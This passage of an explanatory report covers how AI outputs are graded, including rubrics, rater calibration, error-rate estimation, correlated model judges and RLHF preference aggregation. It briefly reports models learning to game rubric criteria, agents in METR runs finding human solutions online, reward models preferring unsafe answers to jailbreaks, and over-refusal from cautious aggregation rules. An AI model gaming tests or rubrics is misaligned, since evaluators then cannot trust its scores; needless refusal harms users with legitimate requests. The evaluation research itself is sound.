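With f = 0 and 34% accepted, g is 50%. With f = 0.10, g falls to (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%. METR's adjusted figures may therefore overstate the models' performance. The gap between tests and maintainers averaged 35 percentage points before the adjustment and 24 after it.

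### What each form misses

A rubric can't record a harm that its authors didn't list. An answer about the scalded hand that meets every criterion but suggests aspirin, which is unsafe for small children, can get full marks if the rubric penalizes only ice and butter. Authors can list things to avoid, as they did for 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?*, but only if they think of them beforehand. Rubrics in biological-risk trials have the same limit.

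Developers can also train a model to score well on a rubric without making it more helpful. A model that gets a point for recommending a doctor may learn to recommend one even for a paper cut. METR warns that optimising for automatic scores could encourage this kind of behaviour. METR had to exclude several of its 2025 runs because the agent found the human solution online.

A holistic verdict can take account of the aspirin, but it doesn't show why the grader rejected an answer. A developer who learns only that a grader failed an answer can't tell whether to fix a dangerous error or an unfriendly sentence. Asking graders for a written reason helps, but they may not give the real one. Jönsson and Balan point out that teachers who expect someone to check their grading probably mention only criteria that seem legitimate.

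### Using both and explaining the conflicts

Graders could fill in a rubric, give a separate overall verdict, and explain any conflict between the two. If a grader rejects an answer that passes the rubric, the explanation may reveal a harm the rubric doesn't list. If a grader accepts an answer that fails the rubric, a criterion may be too strict or the grader too lenient. METR's maintainer study used part of this design, combining tests with a separate verdict and a reason for each rejection. The acceptance rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the reasons showed that more of Opus's rejected changes failed only on code quality.

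The hybrid works only if graders keep the two judgments separate, which they tend not to do. Moons and Vandervieren, in *Blind versus visible checkbox grading*, cite research showing that assessors often change the criteria they selected when the calculated grade doesn't match their overall impression. Such changes would erase the conflicts the hybrid is meant to reveal.

One possible remedy is to hide the points from assessors. In a test on a Flemish mathematics exam, ten assessors marked the same 30 exams by ticking prepared comments, and saw the points attached to the comments on only half of the questions. Hiding the points significantly improved agreement on three of the ten questions and reduced it on one. Over the whole exam, chance-corrected agreement was 0.72 with hidden points and 0.70 with visible points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

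Hiding the points helped most where the marking scheme was strict. On one question, the scheme deducted a third of the marks for a missing bracket, and assessors who could see this ticked "bracket missing" much less often. Hiding the points did harm on a question with a complicated scheme, where assessors seem to have used the points to check their own work. Assessors also preferred to see the points. Evaluators can therefore reasonably hide the total until a grader has submitted both judgments, but only if the rubric is simple enough to use without it.

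Requiring explanations only when the rubric and the verdict conflict saves expert time, but it also gives a tired grader a reason to avoid conflicts, because changing one tick is quicker than writing a paragraph. Evaluators could reduce this temptation by also asking for explanations in a random sample of cases where the two agree. They could also look more closely at graders who almost never report a conflict.

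## Calibration: training, checking and correcting raters

Two graders can use the same rubric and still disagree about whether vague advice to see a doctor earns one point or two. Calibration means training raters to apply a common standard and checking that they keep to it. England's system for calibrating school examiners is well documented because the regulator, Ofqual, publishes research on how consistently exam boards mark. Ofqual's *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014) covers the process from recruiting and training examiners to checks during and after marking. The table sets out a similar sequence for any group of raters.

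| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the standard | Criteria and real cases | Exemplars with agreed scores and reasons | Rater-by-case disagreement |
| Train raters | Exemplars and practice cases | Raters who share an idea of each level | Rater-by-case disagreement, some stringency |
| Admit by test | Unseen cases with agreed scores | A list of admitted raters | Extreme stringency, poor judgment |
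| Insert pre-scored cases | The same kind of case, unannounced | An error record for each rater | Stringency, lapses |
| Double-mark a sample | Ordinary cases, two raters working blind | Agreement on real work | Nothing until someone acts on it |
| Monitor drift | Check results by date | A trend for each rater | Occasion variation |
| Adjudicate splits | Split cases and both scores | One final verdict | Lapses in those cases |
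| Correct scores afterwards | All scores, with shared cases | Adjusted scores | Stringency and other stable error patterns |

### Teaching the standard

Frame-of-reference training gives raters a description of good, middling and poor performance on each criterion, usually with practice cases and feedback. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 because training that warned raters about common errors had produced inconsistent results.

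*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined more than four times as many studies as the previous meta-analysis, from 1994, and found that the training makes ratings more accurate. The largest gains were in recognising what a person had done and in "differential accuracy", which measures whether a rater puts people in the right order on each criterion. A rater's strictness doesn't affect that order, so the training seems to reduce rater-by-case disagreement. But these studies usually measure accuracy by how closely ratings agree with experts' scores.

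It is less clear which part of the training works. *Rater training*, an experiment with a stricter control group than earlier studies used, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Maniar's randomised trial with 47 surgeons, *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, found no significant effect on four tools for assessing suturing and knot-tying, though a trial this size could miss a moderate effect.

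Training can also look more effective than it is if the test resembles the lesson. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which grant reviewers who took an online course reached an intraclass correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.61 for reviewers who only got written information. But the reviewers matched descriptions to points on the rating scale, as the course had taught them to do, and didn't assess any proposals.

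Examiners can still differ widely after training. Homer (2023), in *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, analysed 313,593 station scores from PLAB2, an 18-station examination for international doctors who want to work in the National Health Service. All 862 examiners had trained in advance, and on the day they compared standards in pairs. They gave each candidate a detailed score and a separate overall grade.

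After Homer allowed for the overall grade, examiners' strictness accounted for 34% of the remaining variance in scores, and how widely they spread their scores between weak and strong candidates accounted for another 7%. Two examiners with the same average can differ in spread if one gives weak candidates more points and strong candidates fewer.

The 34% isn't comparable with the 12% found in PACES, because the overall grade already accounts for most of the real differences between candidates. The 34% figure also describes strictness towards candidates with the lowest grade. Homer's estimates imply about a third less variance for "borderline" and "satisfactory" candidates.

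Many of these differences cancelled out over 18 stations. Adjusting for them changed about 10% of results at single stations but less than 4% for the whole examination. Homer had no untrained group, so the study shows that differences in strictness remained after training, but not how large they would have been without it.

### Checking raters while they work

A short admission test lets in many poor raters. Suppose a good rater gives the agreed verdict on 95% of cases and a poor one on 80%. If passing requires seven right out of eight, the good rater passes 94% of the time and the poor one 50%. If it requires 36 out of 40, the good rater still passes 95% of the time, but the poor one only 8%.

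Raters who know they are being tested may also take more care than usual. Exam boards therefore hide pre-marked answers, called seeds, among the ordinary ones. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, explain how this works:

- Senior examiners choose real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each.
- The marking system mixes these answers into each examiner's work, typically at a rate of about 5%.
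- The examiner marks them without knowing which they are.
- If the mark is too far from the definitive one, the board may advise the examiner, retrain them or stop them from marking.

Marking consistency depends on the subject. In 2015, physics examiners gave exactly the definitive mark on 95% of about 2.2 million seeds. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira's update of *Marking consistency metrics* uses data from summer 2017 to estimate the probability that a candidate receives the definitive grade for a whole qualification. This probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification. For every qualification, the probability of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95.

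These figures come from a system that already used training and seeds, so they don't measure the effect of either. They also depend on which answers senior examiners choose as seeds. A board could improve its figures by using only easy seeds, and Rhead and colleagues point out that a seed on which every examiner agrees may be a blank answer.

Choosing seeds at random doesn't work for rare harms. If 2% of transcripts are harmful, 50 random seeds will include about one harmful transcript, which is too few to estimate how many a grader misses. An evaluator has to add harmful and borderline cases on purpose and report misses and false alarms separately.

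Double marking uses ordinary cases, so it can reveal problems that nobody thought to include among the seeds. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) tested whether AI interpretations help people to read poems. Two graders trained together in two-hour sessions, then independently marked the work of the same 70 participants, 17.5% of the sample. Their intraclass correlation for the quality of interpretation and writing was 0.76. This is useful evidence about the scores, but the paper reports no agreement figure from before the sessions, so we can't tell how the training affected agreement.

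When the two marks differ, some English boards use a senior examiner's mark. Others give the candidate the higher mark unless the gap is too large. Random errors don't cancel under the second rule, because the candidate gets the more generous one. If errors are normally distributed, this raises the average mark by up to 0.56 standard deviations of one examiner's error. A safety team that always kept the higher of two harm scores would overstate harm in the same way, which may be acceptable if the team does it deliberately.

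Seeds also help detect drift. If a grader flags 4% of transcripts in the first week and 8% in the third, the grader may have become stricter or the model may have got worse. If the grader's verdicts on comparable seeds have shifted too, the grader is at least part of the cause. As a simpler check, examiners who mark on paper send their team leader a second sample about halfway through, according to Ofqual's *exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018). Overall consistency in England was stable from 2013 to 2017, but individual examiners could still have drifted in opposite directions.

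Feedback may not remove the differences found between raters. Hesselberg and colleagues randomly assigned 42 Norwegian grant reviewers to two kinds of feedback. One group received two personal reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's, and the other received only general information about the committee's earlier scores. Across 2,398 paired reviews, the study found no difference between the groups in how far apart reviewers' scores were, and agreement remained very low in both. The group with general feedback agreed more often on whether a proposal was eligible.

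Reviewers received the second personal report late, when they had finished 70% of their work on average. The reports also mainly described how reviewers used the scale, not which proposals they had misjudged or why, so reviewers could correct little more than their strictness.

### What discussion does to a split

Raters often settle a disagreement by talking it through. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) tested how discussion affects grant scores. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and divided them into four panels, which reviewed overlapping sets from the same 25 cancer research applications. Three reviewers on each panel scored an application independently, announced their scores, discussed it with the panel and scored it again. The rest of the panel then scored it too.

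The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected index like kappa that works for any number of raters.

| | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion greatly increased agreement within each panel but didn't bring the panels closer together. On the nine-point scale, where 1 is best, two panels each gave the application called "Molloy" an average of 3.0 before discussion. Afterwards, one panel still averaged 3.0, but the other averaged 5.0. All three reviewers in the second panel were about to settle on 4 when the chair remarked that the concerns were serious for such a good score, and one after another they changed to 5.

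The evidence that panels moved further apart is weaker than it appears in the table. Each panel discussed only the best-scoring half of its applications, so only 12 could be compared after discussion. The average gap between panels on these 12 grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, an increase just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). But an earlier Finnish study, in which two panels reviewed the same 65 applications, also found that discussion did not improve reliability.

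The procedure also produces some of the agreement within panels. Panel members were expected to score within the range the three reviewers had announced, or to say openly that they had gone outside it. In *Laughter and the Chair* (2019), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues describe how panellists anchor their scores to the ones they have heard. Agreement among twelve panellists after discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve people who scored independently.

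AI evaluators can run into the same problem if each team of graders settles its disagreements separately, because each team may develop its own standard. Giving different teams some of the same cases would reveal this. An outside adjudicator can also produce a single verdict, but that corrects an error only if the adjudicator is right, and it can't remove a difference in values.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

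The Rasch correction used in medical examinations adjusts for a rater's general strictness. Dawid and Skene (1979) present a more detailed method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It estimates how often each rater gives each wrong answer, even when nobody knows the right ones. They developed it for patient records, but it suits any task in which several raters sort the same cases into categories.

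The method starts with a guess about which cases are harmful, such as the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates no longer change.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example that works equally well for harm flags. Suppose 20% of transcripts are harmful, and raters A and B flag a transcript that rater C passes.

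| | If the transcript is harmful | If it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before seeing the verdicts | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A flags it | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B flags it | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C passes it | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| **Product** | **0.00975** | **0.0768** |

The probability that the transcript is harmful is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11. The majority flagged it, but it is probably safe, because A and B often flag safe transcripts and C rarely misses a harmful one.

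The next step updates the raters' error rates. This transcript now counts as 0.11 of a harmful transcript and 0.89 of a safe one. Suppose A also flagged a second transcript that has a 0.95 probability of being harmful, and passed a third that has a 0.04 probability. The three count as 0.89 + 0.05 + 0.96 = 1.90 safe transcripts, and A flagged 0.89 + 0.05 = 0.94 of these. A's estimated false-alarm rate is therefore 0.94 / 1.90, or 49%. A real estimate would use many more transcripts.

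The method can use a biased rater's answers as long as the bias is consistent, and it gives no weight to someone who answers at random. Passonneau and Carpenter used it to label word meanings with up to 25 crowdworkers per item. Most labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed, and the crowdsourced data cost less than half as much. But that certainty is the model's estimate and depends on its assumptions.

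The most important assumption is that raters make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose three graders each miss 10% of harmful transcripts and flag 10% of safe ones, and 20% of transcripts are harmful. If all three pass a transcript and their errors are independent, the probability that it is harmful is:

(0.2 × 0.1³) / (0.2 × 0.1³ + 0.8 × 0.9³) = 0.03%

Suppose instead that they all learned from the same flawed exemplar and miss the same 10% of harmful transcripts. In the formula, 0.1³ becomes 0.1, and the probability rises to 3.3%, about 100 times as high. Dawid and Skene's method can't detect this from the verdicts. Since nobody flags the missed transcripts, the method counts them as safe and estimates that the graders miss almost nothing. If another grader recognises the hazard, the method will tend to record that grader's correct flags as false alarms.

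AI models that act as graders often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in a pair relate. On the main dataset, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent graders. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

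### Checking model graders against people

Because model graders share errors, their agreement with each other can't replace a comparison with human judgments. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers. On a general benchmark the models averaged 92% accuracy, but they made many of the same mistakes, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. On a safety dataset they averaged 71%, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find shared mistakes.

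In *ProactBench* (2026), human raters checked the model grader by judging 60 responses without seeing its scores or knowing which model had written each response. The researchers balanced the sample to include 18 responses that had failed according to the grader, 21 that had partly passed and 21 that had passed. This ensures that the check covers failures, but 18 is too few to estimate precisely how often people agree with the grader about them. If the raters confirmed 15 of the 18, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%.

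The cases used to test a grader should also be new to it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) calibrated an AI judge of political neutrality and then tested it on separate cases, where it reached an F1 of 0.86 against the experts' adjudicated verdicts. The experts agreed only moderately before adjudication (alpha = 0.72), so a different group might have settled some of the disputed cases differently.

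When raters discuss their disagreements before agreement is measured, the result can overstate how often they would agree independently. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of AI flattery, a model grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples, and pairs of human raters agreed 94% of the time. But the raters had already discussed their conflicting cases, and the study warns that the 94% doesn't represent independent agreement. The grader was also more likely than people to label a borderline answer as inappropriate agreement. This bias distorts the absolute rate of flattery, but it partly cancels out when the same grader compares two models.

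A good overall correlation can hide disagreement about why responses fail. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge of AI behaviour with 50 people, found a correlation of 0.84 between their scores, and described the judge as well calibrated. But the judge and the people often selected different criteria as reasons for failing a response, with an F1 of only 0.11, compared with 0.69 for passing. The judge can therefore help to rank models, but its reasons for failing a response are a poor guide to what a developer should fix.

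### Agreement on a wrong standard

Every step in this sequence can spread a mistake. If the senior experts have overlooked a hazard, new graders learn from their exemplars to overlook it too, people who notice it fail the admission test, and each correct flag on a seed counts as an error. Agreement then rises because graders share the same mistake, and the evaluation becomes less valid.

Pressure to reach an agreement target adds to the risk. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in companies, would use a measure in a go-or-stop decision only if graders reach a kappa of 0.6, and would otherwise revise the rubric. Revising it is sensible if the wording is unclear, but the target also gives a team a reason to drop hard questions.

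Calibration can also suppress a justified minority view. A grader with experience of abusive relationships may see a threat in a message that others find harmless. If training teaches that grader to give the usual answer, the evaluation no longer benefits from that experience.

These are good reasons to change how evaluators calibrate, but not to stop. Without a common standard, a verdict depends on who grades the answer, and a careless grader looks the same as a perceptive one. Evaluators can keep the benefits of calibration and limit the damage by recording each rater's independent score and reasons before any discussion, and saving them afterwards. Pier and colleagues needed the earlier scores to show that discussion produced the agreement within panels. New evidence can also show that a recorded dissent was right.

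Evaluators can use seeds to check the experts' marks as well as the raters. If 30 of 40 graders flag a seed that the experts marked as safe, either the training failed or the experts were wrong. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive mark may be wrong when most examiners give a different one, and that some answers deserve more than one legitimate mark. An evaluator could have new experts review such cases without seeing the original verdict, and accept a range of scores where those experts find that more than one is justified.

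This check fails if nearly all the graders share the experts' mistake, so evaluators also need to test the standard against outcomes, as Baughan and Sexton did when they compared driving faults with later accidents. This is possible for many AI tasks: a programmer can run the code, and a doctor can compare medical advice with what is known to help patients. For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, evaluators can test only parts of the standard. For example, they can check under safe conditions whether a step that graders called unworkable really fails.

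## Preference labels and what a majority vote discards

Calibration works best when there is a standard to teach. When a developer asks people which of two chatbot answers they prefer, there may be no standard, and someone who picks the shorter answer hasn't made a mistake. But the developer usually combines everyone's preference labels into one set of scores and trains the model on them.

### From a choice to a reward

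*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used human rankings to train InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking shows which answer the contractor preferred in every pair. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used its scores to train InstructGPT. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

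Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula predicts that half of choices will favour A. A lead of 1 for A raises this to 73%, and a lead of 3 to 95%. The formula has the same form as the Rasch model used for medical examiners, with the second answer's score in place of a question's difficulty. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

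### Division and noise produce the same score

Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B. The score gap that best fits these choices is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The best-fitting gap is also about 0.41 if everyone is unsure and picks A 60% of the time.

| | Divided population | Unsure population |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that favour A | 60% | 60% |
| Fitted gap between the scores | 0.41 | 0.41 |
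| Two different people agree | 52% | 52% |
| The same person agrees with their earlier choice | 100% | 52% |

Two different people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 in both populations, so the developer can't use inter-rater agreement to distinguish the populations either and has to ask the same people again.

The distinction matters because people who are unsure would be about equally happy with either answer, while in a divided population either answer goes against the firm wishes of at least 40% of people.

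Real labellers are somewhere in between. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. With only two options, people who pick their favourite 80% of the time would also make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes and this much inconsistency would agree with each other just as often. Agreement of around 70% between labellers therefore doesn't prove that their tastes differ, though a sample of ten people gives only a rough idea of how inconsistent labellers are.

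*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't express a preference. It re-analyses *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. One person had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, a person's scores for two requests that meant the same thing differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

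Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters scored harm about 13 points higher than the rest, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm ratings towards leniency. But a strict rater who gives almost everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so some of the removed raters may have been lenient or willing to use the whole scale rather than careless. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

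Having people label the same response twice also can't show whether they disagree because they hold different values or because they understood the question differently. One person may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both will pass a consistency check. The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a response made its limits clear had this problem, and a clearer question would help more than a second round of labels.

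### Agreement rates before and after filtering

The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had not taken OpenAI's screening test did so 77.3% of the time. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. With two options and no ties, chance agreement is 50%, so these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45, 0.55 and 0.26.

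Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and answered labellers' questions. That may explain part of the gap, but the two companies also used different prompts and answers, and Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers.

Some newer datasets report much higher agreement, largely because their makers removed conflicting labels before measuring it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. The raw labels had a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, of 0.489. The researchers then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average near zero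 raised it further to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 on 40,476 pairs, also after keeping the three closest labels and dropping pairs where they differed widely.

Selecting the closest labels can create agreement even when people choose at random. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three must make the same choice, so keeping the three closest labels would give a kappa of 1. The HelpSteer scale has more than two levels, so the effect is weaker there, but it still inflates agreement.

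Recent studies without this kind of selection find much lower agreement. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 AI responses, and Krippendorff's alpha between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas made the same choice 44% of the time but directly contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person chose a tie and the other didn't. Comparing the 44% with InstructGPT's 73% therefore requires knowing how each study treated ties.

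### What labellers disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of split labels in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if people preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

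They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a pair could have more than one cause. Answer length was a cause in 38% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in an answer were a cause in 14% and 24%, respectively. People also disagreed when prompts were vague. For example, when a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one answer described the server and the other imitated its command line. Safety was a cause in 16% of the MultiPref pairs and none of those in HelpSteer2.

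Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste and not noise. Their categories are useful for understanding what labellers disagree about, but they rest on the researchers' own reading of the examples, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Each labeller also judged a pair only once. Someone who doesn't care about length might choose the long answer today and the short one tomorrow, and that pair would look like a dispute about length.

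PRISM links ratings to the people who gave them. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message and rated up to four models' replies. Model rankings differed between groups of participants. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But these are among the largest differences in many comparisons, and even random samples of 100 people gave noticeably different rankings. People also chose their own topics, so a model could rank low in a region because of what people there asked about.

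In another test, Kirk and colleagues let different samples of Americans choose one model for everyone. The models chosen by samples of 100 men tended to suit other people less well than the models chosen by representative samples. The models chosen by samples of 100 white people raised the average rating across the population but lowered it among people who weren't white.

The most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model will satisfy everyone. They are probably right, but this figure alone doesn't show it, because people who all mildly preferred the same model but chose inconsistently could produce the same 45%.

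A label also can't record a preference for an answer the labeller wasn't shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in five countries chose between answers that expressed different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when language models produced four answers in the usual way, at least one of the four expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. If all the answers share the same outlook, labellers will seem to agree more than they do.

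### Why the majority's choice can still lose

A reward model trained on pooled labels from a divided population doesn't simply follow the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It can be the labeller's identity, income or mood, or the question the labeller was trying to answer.

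They proved that Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

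| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Although 60% of people prefer A to B, B gets the highest reward. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B. This may be a reasonable compromise, since B is nobody's last choice. But the developer hasn't chosen it, and it depends on which other answers were compared, because A would have won without C.

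Labellers can also manipulate the result. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, and A wins.

The labels don't show how much people care, either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose every student gains one point from other information, while reading about the grant gives 80% of students nothing and the other 20% ten points. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points per student on average, twice as much as the other information, but 80% of labels favor the other information.

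### How the remedies treat a split

The two invented populations, one divided 60 to 40 and one unsure, show how the main remedies differ.

| Remedy | Divided population | Unsure population |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A usually wins and the 40% disappear | A usually wins, which does little harm |
| Discarding split pairs | The model learns nothing from the pair | The model learns nothing from the pair |
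| Predicting the full distribution | The model predicts a 60–40 split | The model predicts a 60–40 split |
| Separate models for groups | Each side gets its answer if the groups match the division | The groups get much the same answer |
| Written policy | The policy decides | The policy decides |

Majority voting works well against noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using the most common label from three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But in a divided population, it exaggerates the majority's lead. When five people are drawn from the 60–40 population, the majority favours A 68% of the time. Over many similar pairs, the fitted gap therefore grows from 0.41 to 0.77, and would keep growing with more labellers per pair.

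Discarding split pairs avoids training on labels that may be mistakes, but it also removes evidence that people disagree. Users will still ask about contested subjects, and the reward model will still score the answers. Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that standard reward models favour one answer about as strongly when people disagree as when they agree.

A developer can instead keep the proportions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses "soft labels", which record, for example, that three of five people chose A, not just that A won. Other methods predict a range of scores for each answer. *Diverging Preferences* tested whether such models could tell a strongly contested pair from one that people agreed on. Guessing would succeed half the time. The best succeeded 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, which is still far from dependable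 but better than the 44% to 49% for Bradley-Terry models.

The predicted range is useful only if it changes what the developer does. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They then showed the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A standard model preferred the unsafe answer in 25.1% of pairs. Two models that predicted a range of scores did worse when the researchers used only the average (30.5% and 32.1%). Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the better model's rate to 13.4%, and its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was only two percentage points below the standard model's. The range still mixes disagreement between people with noise, because the method also counts a person's own inconsistency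 as hidden context.

OpenAI's researchers suggested that InstructGPT's successors could include separate models for different groups, which could serve people whose tastes really differ. But preferences varied widely within each of the five countries in the survey of 15,000 people, so building a model for each country would still mean averaging over many disagreements. Someone would also have to define the groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that methods meant to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

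Written policies settle some questions before labelling begins. Splitting an unclear question into parts can increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when asked about them separately, but 61.7% when asked for one overall preference. A policy can also set which goal takes priority when the two conflict. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labellers can apply a shared priority more consistently than priorities they each choose themselves, but their agreement then shows that they followed the policy, not that they approve of it.

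An evaluation can also penalise a model for following its developer's policy on when to refuse. *Diverging Preferences* examined the 50 prompts that its model rated most divisive in the WildBench benchmark. On 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time.

### One standard for safety, or several

The best argument for a single safety standard is that people other than the users are also at risk. If someone wants help to poison a neighbour, the neighbour's interests count even though the neighbour never labels an answer. A chatbot that adapted its safety rules to each user's values would also be easy to exploit, since a person who wanted dangerous help could claim to have permissive values. And some safety questions, such as whether a dose of medicine is lethal, have factual answers that don't depend on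 the labeller's culture.

The case for plural judgments is that many questions about harm don't have factual answers, and a single standard usually reflects the views of whoever the developer hired. The labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and safety ratings can vary with a rater's background. OpenAI's researchers suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

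Defenders of one standard can accept this, because a single standard needn't be the majority's. A developer could consult the people most affected and write a policy that protects them. *Diverging Preferences* mentions the most cautious option, which is to refuse whenever anyone thinks the model should. But under this rule, one labeller's mistake is enough to cause a refusal. If ten labellers each independently object to a safe answer by mistake 5% of the time, at least one will object to about 40% of safe answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The chatbot would then refuse many people who had good reasons to ask.

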